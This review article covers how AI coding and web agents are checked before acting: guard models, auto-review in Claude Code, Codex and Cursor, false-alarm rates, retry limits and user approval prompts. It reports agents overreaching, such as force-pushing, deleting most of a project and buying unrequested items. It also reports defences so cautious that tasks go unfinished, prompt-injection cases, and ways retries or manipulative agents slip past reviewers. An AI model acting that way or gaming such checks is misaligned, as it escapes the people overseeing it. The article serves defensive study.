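SeerGuard prevented roughly two-thirds of the harmful outcomes, but both agents completed about a quarter fewer low-risk tasks. Each action check took about 1.7 seconds.

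An agent can replace a rejected action and continue the task. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes WAC, a web agent that simulates the result of each candidate action one step ahead. A judge model scores each result 0 if it predicts the action will fail, 0.5 if it predicts the action will partly complete the task, and 1 if it predicts the action will complete it. If every candidate scores below a threshold, the agent receives the judge's reasons and generates new candidates, keeping the best of the old ones. After a fixed number of rounds, it executes the highest-scoring candidate, even if that candidate is still below the threshold.

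That last step would be dangerous in a hazard check, because the least bad candidate could still delete the user's files. WAC's score also measures expected success at the task, so the Python upgrade could score well. Shen and colleagues tested only task completion. Compared with an agent that simulates candidates but can't send them back, WAC raised completion from 22.7% to 24.5% on one benchmark and from 14.7% to 16.0% on another, a gain of about four tasks on each.

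### Penalising changes to what the agent could do next

Another approach, *attainable utility preservation*, doesn't require anyone to list the hazards. Turner and colleagues introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve other goals. The rationale, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), is that an action with large effects on many other goals probably also affects what the user really wants.

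The original method applies the penalty to an agent's reward during learning. Adapted to a choice between candidates, and leaving out a scaling factor, the score is

V(a) − λ × (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

V and λ are the task value and penalty weight, as before, and n is the number of other goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could still achieve goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty is the average change across the other goals.

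With invented numbers, the Python example looks like this:

| Other goal | After doing nothing | After upgrading the system's Python | After creating a virtual environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a security update | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Run the nightly backup | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Edit a photo | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The upgrade changes the three values by 0.8, 0.7 and 0, an average of 0.5. The virtual environment changes none of them. If the upgrade has a task value of 0.90 and the virtual environment 0.85, then at λ = 1 they score 0.40 and 0.85. The virtual environment scores higher whenever λ is above 0.1.

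The goals in this example are ones a user might have, but much cruder goals can also work. In the 2019 paper's small simulated environments, randomly generated goals were enough for agents to earn their main reward while avoiding side effects that nobody had specified.

The agent still has to predict the damage. It can't give the security update a value of 0.1 unless it predicts that the upgrade will break the package manager. The method replaces the list of hazards with long-range predictions, which are far harder to make about a real computer than about a small simulation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* addresses part of this problem by allowing other scoring functions in place of the Q values. Its method also adjusts λ during use, with a formal guarantee on the rate of violations.

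The choice of baseline is also difficult. Amodei and colleagues' objection to comparing outcomes with the starting state applies here too. Comparing them with a world in which the agent had never acted would let an agent that had restarted a crashed server reduce its penalty by crashing it again. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step, which removes this incentive. But doing nothing isn't always safe. If an upgrade is half finished and the package manager is already broken, repairing it would receive a large penalty because the repair would greatly change what the agent can do.

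The penalty can also miss harm to other people. An agent that posts a user's password online may be just as able to install updates, run backups and edit photos as it was before.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Harm is easier to predict when it is only moments away and few objects are involved. In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues demonstrated a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulator that tried out each of the robot's possible next movements. It had to simulate only a few moving objects over a short time. A second robot played a person walking towards a hole, and when the simulation showed the person falling in, the first robot moved to intercept them. When two people were heading for the hole, the robot sometimes wavered between them and saved neither.

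An agent's action on a computer may cause a failure only many steps later. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability qⁿ. At 95% per step, that is about 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty. Accuracy may fall faster than this, because after one mistake the model predicts the next step from an incorrect state. However, many mistakes, such as getting the position of a button wrong, don't affect safety.

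SeerGuard and WAC limit these errors by predicting only one step. They could catch the Python upgrade only if the model judging the predicted screen could also infer what would happen later. DreamGuard also predicts one step at a time, but it updates its summary with the actual result, so its errors are less likely to accumulate. However, it was trained to recognise danger no more than three steps away.

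SafePred uses a language model to predict long-term effects directly, without predicting the intermediate steps. A model may be able to predict that changing the system's Python is likely to break other software, even if it can't predict the next twenty screens. But the prediction depends on general knowledge, and nothing checks whether that knowledge applies to the computer in use. The model may warn about a dependency that isn't on the computer, or miss an unusual one.

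An agent can sometimes check for a hazard instead of predicting it. Before upgrading Python, it could list the programs that rely on the current version, which changes nothing and may reveal the hazard. If some dependencies remain unknown, a check could require the plan to be safe in several possible configurations of the system. Observing the result of the upgrade would also correct a bad prediction, but by then the package manager may no longer work.

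## How many false alarms do these checks raise, and what do they cost?

The best evidence of how often a check interrupts ordinary work comes from Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, three coding agents in daily use. Each has a mode in which a guard model, rather than the user, reviews some of the agent's actions.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers, and only the third reaches the guard model:

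- Tier 1 covers tools that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user's own settings allow. Auto mode suspends the broadest of those settings.
- Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project folder. These run without review because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
- Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Deleting branches on the server falls here.

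A tier 3 action goes through up to two stages. In the first, the guard model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system in March 2026) gives a one-word verdict, with an instruction to block if in doubt. The action runs unless the model flags it. If it is flagged, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict decides whether the action runs. Few actions reach this slower second stage.

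The guard receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't, or tool outputs, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic added both, the guard became worse at judging overreach. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, misses fell to their lowest level, but the guard blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Even the version Anthropic chose can't determine whether an agent that tries to cancel "job abc123" looked up that ID or invented it, if the user never mentioned it.

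The guard's instructions tell it to judge an action by what it does, however it is worded. The guard treats a chain of commands as one action and checks what any script written by the agent would do. It treats anything the agent chose for itself, such as deleting branches in bulk, as unauthorised until the user authorises it. By default it trusts only the project's own repository, but users can add other servers and services.

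Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overreached | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage therefore clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flags, but also about 11% of the overreaching ones.

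The 17% is 9 misses out of 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the guard's miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases, since 3 out of 52 is 5.8% and 4 is 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee rejected or that someone flagged afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

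In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) without mentioning force-pushing, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases, the guard treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the guard's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Requiring more explicit consent would probably raise more false alarms over harmless uses of sensitive tools, which were already StepGuard's most common kind of false alarm.

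### How many of the alarms are real?

Anthropic's error rates make it possible to work this out for auto mode at different base rates. If π is the base rate, m the false-negative rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 1,000 are hazardous. With 17% misses, the guard stops 830 of the hazardous actions. With 0.4% false alarms, it also stops about 4,000 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 17% of its alarms are real. The same calculation for three base rates gives:

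| Base rate | Real alarms, first stage alone | Real alarms, both stages |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| One in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The uncertainty about the miss rate matters much less here. At a base rate of one in 1,000, raising the miss rate from 9% to 30% lowers the share of alarms that are real only from about 19% to 15%.

In the example with a million actions, the second stage prevents about 81,000 false alarms but lets through 104 more hazardous actions, or one extra miss for every 780 false alarms avoided. Using the first stage alone would make sense only if a miss did more than 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. That might well be true of a deleted production database, and Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

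Even rare false alarms add up over a long session. If they were independent, an agent taking 100 actions at a 0.4% false-alarm rate would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one. At the first stage's 8.5% rate, it would almost certainly have several.

Anthropic doesn't say what share of its employees' tool calls were hazardous, or how it knew that the 40 or so real calls the guard blocked were harmless. If one call in 1,000 was hazardous, about eight of those blocks would have been correct.

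### Codex

Codex normally works inside a sandbox and has to ask the user before doing anything outside it. With Auto-review switched on, a second agent answers those requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials. After the other three it stopped and asked the user, who would have been interrupted 720 times under manual approval.

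The sandbox keeps thousands of harmless actions out of review, so a larger share of the reviewer's alarms are correct. Suppose one of the 10,000 actions was hazardous, and it was among the 720 that were reviewed. At the error rates OpenAI's researchers measured, about one denial in eight would be correct. If the reviewer examined all 10,000 actions with the same error rates, about one denial in a hundred would be correct.

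To estimate false alarms, the researchers took requests that users had approved in March 2026 and found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. If the users' approvals were all correct, the reviewer's false-positive rate was 0.9%. But users approve nearly everything they are asked about, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real hazards that users approved too readily.

The researchers measured misses on artificial cases, because dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. According to Trębacz and colleagues, when the reviewer allowed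 these additional cases, it was mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and the researchers often agreed.

The reviewer sees more than Claude Code's guard does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. This extra information could show where "job abc123" came from, but it also gives a manipulative agent or a hidden instruction a way to reach the reviewer. Testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

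### Cursor

Cursor's guard can also open files before it decides, since a command like `python script.py` doesn't show what the script does. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the guard blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. After many of these blocks, the agent chooses another approach without involving the user, and about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode have at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

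The developers tested the guard on 6,122 labelled examples drawn from about 12 hours of their colleagues' sessions. They added artificial examples of rarer dangers, such as reading secrets or changing production data. They haven't published a false-positive or false-negative rate from these tests.

They noticed that the guard sometimes gave different verdicts on the same case, which they call "flapping". If it allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, for example, they took this as a sign that the instructions were too vague and tightened them. Flapping also makes error rates harder to interpret, because in a single run such a case may count as a success or a failure by chance.

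### Why these figures can't rank the products

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked or denied | 0.4% of real tool calls | 0.9% of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Misses | 17% of 52 real overreaching actions | 9.7% of artificial overeager actions | Not published |

The percentages in the first row have different denominators. Codex's seven denials are about 1% of the reviewed actions in the snapshot but 0.07% of all actions. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its 10,000 tool calls skipped the guard under the first two tiers. If half of them did, the rate among reviewed actions would be 0.8% instead of 0.4%. Cursor's 4% includes correct blocks as well as false alarms. A guard that reviews only the most doubtful actions will also block a larger share of what it reviews.

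The miss rates were measured on different hazards. The danger may also be more obvious in an artificial case than in a real session, where the agent has a plausible reason for what it does. All the figures come from the developers, who based the false-alarm estimates for Claude Code and Codex on their own employees' work. Those employees may phrase requests more precisely than other users, or work on projects whose servers the guard already recognises.

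### Newer and independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* reports the first independent evaluation of auto mode, using tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, researchers from HKUST in Hong Kong and ETH Zurich built 128 scenarios from four kinds of task. One was branch cleanup. They varied how specific the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Claude Opus labelled the 253 resulting actions, with people checking its work:

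| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 142 hazardous actions | 27 | 115 |
| 111 harmless actions | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the hazardous actions and 19.8% of the harmless ones, so a hazardous action was no more likely to be blocked than a harmless one.

Much of this came from the tiers, though. The agents made 93 of their changes by routes such as editing project files, often because the command-line tool they expected was missing. Tier 2 lets such edits run without review, and besthub.dev counts all 93 as misses. If that is correct, the guard checked only 49 hazardous actions and blocked 27 of them, a miss rate of 45%. That is still far above Anthropic's 17%, but the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so neither error rate describes ordinary use. The result does suggest that a low false-alarm rate on routine traffic can hide poor judgment when the user's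 permission is unclear.

More favourable figures followed in August. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Auto mode's miss rate in simulated attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. It is hard to judge how these improvements affect ordinary users without a false-alarm rate for the improved guard, and the 0.4% figure dates from March.

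Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt-injection attacks on Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. On the same benchmark, 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. This comparison doesn't measure the guards alone, because a model that ignores the attacker's instruction never proposes the hazardous action.

### The cost in unfinished work

A false alarm matters most when it stops the agent from finishing the task. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences for tool-using agents and proposes its own, TAS, which combines a running total of risk with a focus on the worst outcomes. Both ideas come from the discussion of selection rules.

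Before an action runs, TAS samples 200 possible outputs for it and assigns each a cost. It then averages roughly the worst 5%, giving the most weight to the very worst, and compares the result with what remains of the task's budget of 20. If the action fits, TAS runs it and deducts its cost from the budget. If not, TAS returns the agent to its previous state, rules out that action and asks for another. After repeated failures, for example three, it ends the task with a standard safe response.

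Each action's cost comes partly from hand-written rules. An action that looks critical starts at 12, and the rules multiply this by 1.8 if it sends something over a network and by another 1.8 if the target is outside the organisation. Under the rules, an ordinary email to a customer would therefore have a cost of at least 39, almost twice the budget for the entire task, though a score from GPT-5-mini also enters the final cost and can lower it. Harmless steps also use up the budget, since 50 simple searches would exhaust it even at the rules' minimum of 0.4 each.

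The paper reports "false positive" rates from about 37% to 90% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Those rates are mislabelled. Each one equals 100% minus the share of tasks that the agent completed, as given in another table, and each "false negative" rate equals the share of attacks that succeeded. Even the agent without a defence has a "false positive" rate of 43.3%, although it had no check that could raise an alarm. Under more accurate headings, the results are:

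| Defence | Tasks not completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 47.5% |
| TAS | 36.7% | 3.9% |
| Progent (limits on tool use) | 37.3% | 46.5% |
| Firewalls on tool inputs and outputs | 47.2% | 12.7% |
| GuardAgent (a separate guard agent) | 65.1% | 5.0% |
| DRIFT (changing rules and isolation) | 69.4% | 15.8% |
| AgentSentinel (interception of sensitive operations) | 89.8% | 5.0% |

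AgentSentinel stopped most attacks but left 46.5 percentage points more tasks unfinished than an agent with no defence, while TAS left slightly fewer unfinished than the undefended agent. The pattern was similar with GPT-5.2, a stronger model, which completed 76.9% of tasks without a defence, 76.4% with TAS and 14.6% with AgentSentinel.

TAS also took 2.34 times as much computation as the undefended agent. When Pan and colleagues deliberately corrupted 10% of its risk scores on another benchmark, successful attacks rose by only half a percentage point, but task completion fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. They call the method robust based on the attack rate, which does not reflect the larger drop in task completion.

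Some developers report no false alarms. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) tested a system that separates the agent's reasoning from the program that executes its actions. He sent 280 attacks directly to the check, as if an attacker had already taken control of the agent. The default configuration blocked 98.9% of them with no false alarms, and the strictest blocked all of them.

Zero false alarms can be weak evidence if the test contains few harmless actions. With 50 harmless actions and no alarms, the true rate could still be about 6%, which is 15 times Claude Code's published rate. Readers also need the strictest configuration's false-alarm rate to interpret its perfect block rate. Parallax could reduce false alarms indirectly, because it saves the system's state before a destructive action so that the user can restore it. This makes a miss less harmful, so the threshold formula justifies blocking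 fewer actions.

### Safer robots that finish less

Extra caution can leave work unfinished even when nothing blocks the agent. In *ResponsibleRobotBench*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested robot planners on simulated tasks such as lighting a candle near flour. On four tasks, they compared ordinary instructions with "defence prompts" that stressed avoiding the risk, for example by telling the robot to move the flour first.

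With these prompts, GPT-4o ended 73% of runs in a safe state, up from 66%. But it completed the task safely in 21% of runs, down from 59%, and ended safely with the task unfinished in 52%, up from 7%.

The same prompts raised safe completion from 19% to 47% in Qwen2-VL-7B, a weaker model, and by 3 points in its 72-billion-parameter version. All three models ended in a safe state more often, so a designer can't assume that a warning that makes a planner safer will leave it as useful. These are older models, and current ones may respond differently.

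The benchmark also shows that a false alarm does no harm if nothing acts on it. In a candle-lighting task with no flour nearby, GPT-4o initially predicted a fire hazard in 88 of 100 runs, then lit the candle safely every time. A filter that acted on those predictions would have stopped 88 harmless runs. However, ignoring predictions is unsafe when the hazard is real. In a fruit-cutting task with a person's hand near the knife, GPT-4o mini recognised the danger in all 100 runs but cut the fruit anyway, and every run ended in an unsafe state.

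### Retries after a denial

False alarms disrupt the coding agents less because the agents can try something else. When Claude Code's guard blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. Anthropic says a false alarm then usually results in a single retry. In the branch example, the agent could delete only the local copies instead.

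In Codex's internal use, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. This reduces the time lost to false alarms, so the check can be stricter. In the earlier example, a false alarm wasted ten minutes and a miss wasted 190, which gave a threshold of 5%. Suppose a successful retry takes one minute and false alarms end that way as often as denials did in the Codex snapshot, four times in seven. The average false alarm then wastes just under five minutes, and the threshold drops to about 2.5%. Seven denials are far too few to establish that figure, and some of them may have been correct rather than false alarms.

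Retries also give a hazardous action more chances to get through. If a check misses 17% of hazardous actions and its verdicts are independent, an agent that tried three versions of the same hazardous action would get at least one through 43% of the time. With 20 versions, that would rise to 98%. The real figures would be lower if verdicts on similar actions are not independent, which is probably the case. But because of flapping, even an identical action can pass on a second try. In Gomes and McPeak's example, an action blocked once would have a 60% chance of passing if the agent proposed it again.

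Both Claude Code and Codex therefore limit denials:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Other limit | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews within a turn |
| At the limit | Asks the user, or ends the process if no user is available | Ends the current turn |

The second limit is necessary because an approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent could otherwise continue indefinitely by mixing harmless actions with its attempts. False alarms alone should rarely reach these limits. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 reviewed actions on average to produce 20.

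False alarms can still cluster. If the guard doesn't know that a company's server is trustworthy, it may block every attempt to use it, and retrying won't help until the user corrects the settings. OpenAI similarly advises Codex users to add narrow permissions if too many routine actions need review, such as one for running a project's tests, and to avoid broad ones that cover every Python command.

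Requests for help also need a limit. In the fruit-cutting task, GPT-4o asked for simulated human assistance in 88 runs and completed 80 of them safely, but it made 168 requests in total, 80 of which were repeats. In one run of another task, putting down a knife, it asked for help seven times between failed movements and never finished.

After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround, and to either continue with a "materially safer alternative" or ask the user. Codex reports reviewer timeouts separately so that the agent doesn't mistake them for a judgment that the action is unsafe. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one more try. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

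## What do users do when an action is flagged?

The narrowest override approves a single action, as when a Codex user lets the agent retry a denied action once, and later actions are still checked. A *standing permission* lets every later action of some type run without a prompt. Users can also switch the check off entirely. In the branch example, a user could approve the deletion of one named branch, allow every command that begins with `git push`, or run the agent with approval prompts turned off. The `git push` rule would let the agent delete any branch on the server, or overwrite the server's history, without a check.

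### What a 93% acceptance rate means

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, even if nothing looks dangerous. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% figure could come from careful users as well as careless ones. Most prompted actions are harmless, so someone who read every prompt carefully would still accept nearly all of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompted actions are hazardous. A user who accepts 93% rejects 70, and those 70 could include all 10 hazardous actions or none. To judge how careful users are, researchers need separate approval rates for actions the user wanted and actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

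### An experiment with user-written rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US residents who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

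There were three groups:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people worked with a model that had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreaching ones.
- 35 people first wrote rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

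| | Asked every time | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking every time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from asking every time remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gap was similar, at 25.0 points, among people randomly assigned at the start.

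The rules blocked so little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, users approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach there. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

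Yan also compared how often people approved the overreaching actions they were shown:

| Overreaching action | Asked every time | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Buy a lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

These figures don't show that writing rules makes people more permissive. Everyone in the first two groups saw all seven actions, but people in the rules group saw an action only if they had set their rule for it to "ask". People who chose "never" for private information would probably have refused at a prompt, but they aren't counted in the 73.9%. Counting the 31 automatic blocks as refusals and the 15 automatic executions as approvals lowers the overall figure from 66.8% to 60.4%. This selection may therefore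 explain only part of the gap. The groups also differed in how many prompts they saw and when, and the experiment can't separate these influences.

"Overreach" here means an action that the task didn't require. Some users may have welcomed such actions anyway, and almost everyone approved the call to the airport. Users may also have been more relaxed because no real money or private data was at stake.

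People who were asked every time approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones, so they did distinguish between the two. If only one action in 100 had been overreaching, they would have approved about 94% of all prompts. Anthropic's 93% acceptance rate is therefore compatible with users who pay some attention but still approve two-fifths of overreaching actions.

### Blanket permissions and switching the check off

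Some users avoid prompts by granting very broad permissions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, which permits almost anything a script can do. One configuration file allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with checks switched off.

Users can grant a broad permission when they only want a small change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex displayed a long shell script and offered an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. Choosing that option would also allow later edits to other files.

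Claude Code's auto mode suspends broad permissions, including those for any shell command, any script in languages such as Python, and any command run through a package manager. If these permissions still applied, the commands that can do the most damage would bypass the guard model. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of suspended rules will always be incomplete.

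Other users switch the prompts off. New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study by Anthropic. The figure exceeds 40% by a user's 750th session, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which covers the same study. Anthropic interprets the increase as growing trust. It could also reflect fatigue, or cautious users quitting before they reach 750 sessions.

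Users who approve everything in advance may still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes the difference as small. An interruption comes too late if the agent has already permanently deleted something.

### What programmers say they read

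Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| Reported behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Refuses to give blanket permission | 22.4% |
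| Checks requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

The answers suggest that many people check unexpected or destructive requests more closely, and check less when the agent works in a sandbox or has been reliable before. One interviewee complained that without blanket approval, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said he would read nothing and just test the result.

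This approach works best when the danger is visible in the request, as in a command that says "delete". It would not help with a script that hides the deletion. The survey also relies on self-reports, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or could have been made to do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed too little information, for example only the command `python3 setup.py`. Six cases involved both problems.

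One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% involved losses that were at least partly permanent.

People rarely publish reports about sessions that go well, so the 80 cases don't show how much automatic approval raises the risk. Users were also rarely the only cause. The model's mistakes contributed to the problems in 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software around the model contributed in 218.

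### Older evidence from warnings

Clinicians have long dealt with frequent alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that prescribers overrode 52.6% of alerts about problems such as drug interactions and allergies. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, but the share ranged from 12% for kidney-function alerts to 92% for allergy alerts. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are poor, that the users are careless, or both.

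People don't dismiss every browser warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a website's encryption, they clicked through a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. A warning's design and the situations in which it appears can evidently make a large difference to how often users click through.

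False alarms can lead people to ignore real ones (the "cry wolf" effect), but they don't always. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts warning air traffic controllers of possible collisions, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that they neglected real conflicts or reacted more slowly. Controllers had often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded.

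Like people who see drug alerts and browser warnings, users of AI agents are interrupted often, mostly about nothing serious. But a drug alert or browser warning appears because software has detected a sign of danger, whereas an agent in manual mode may ask about every command. Prompts from a guard model are closer to these older warnings.

The people in the older studies also knew more about what they were approving. A doctor has chosen the drug, and a controller can see the aircraft on a screen. An agent's user has to judge an action that the agent chose, and the agent may have based that choice on files the user has never opened.

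Finally, an agent can respond to a refusal by trying something else. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. The researchers recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file, for instance, may also want to stop it from getting the password any other way.

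### Prompts that show the consequences

An approval prompt can be accurate and still not show the user that an action is dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains raw invoices.

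The researchers asked 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
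| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the last interface, the reviewer of the invoice request would read that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The prompt doesn't show whether this breaks the user's limits.

Most of the improvement came from providing more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. Organising the facts this way made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

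The fuller prompts also took at least twice as long to review as the short description. Programmers who see one unsafe request in several hundred may read less closely than the volunteers, who saw one every other time. The displays also relied on the software having traced the consequence correctly. In a separate test, the monitor that would supply this information detected 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers may trust a confidently worded but incorrect summary, but haven't yet tested this.

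Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also state whether the user can undo the action, and how. For the branch deletion, a prompt could list the branches, mark those with work that exists nowhere else, and show whether the server keeps a backup. The suggestion comes from interviews in which people said reversibility affected their decisions, so it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

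### Fewer prompts

If users can undo an action, the agent may not need to ask in advance. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stores an agent's changes separately until the user accepts or discards them. The agent can inspect what each command changed and return to an earlier state. YoloFS still asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because a user can't undo a password leak.

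Agents using YoloFS succeeded on about 99% of 112 routine tasks, as often as those using the normal file system, and with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but YoloFS kept them out of the user's real files until the final review, where a tired user could still accept them. YoloFS also can't reverse a deletion on a shared server, so it would not solve the branch example.

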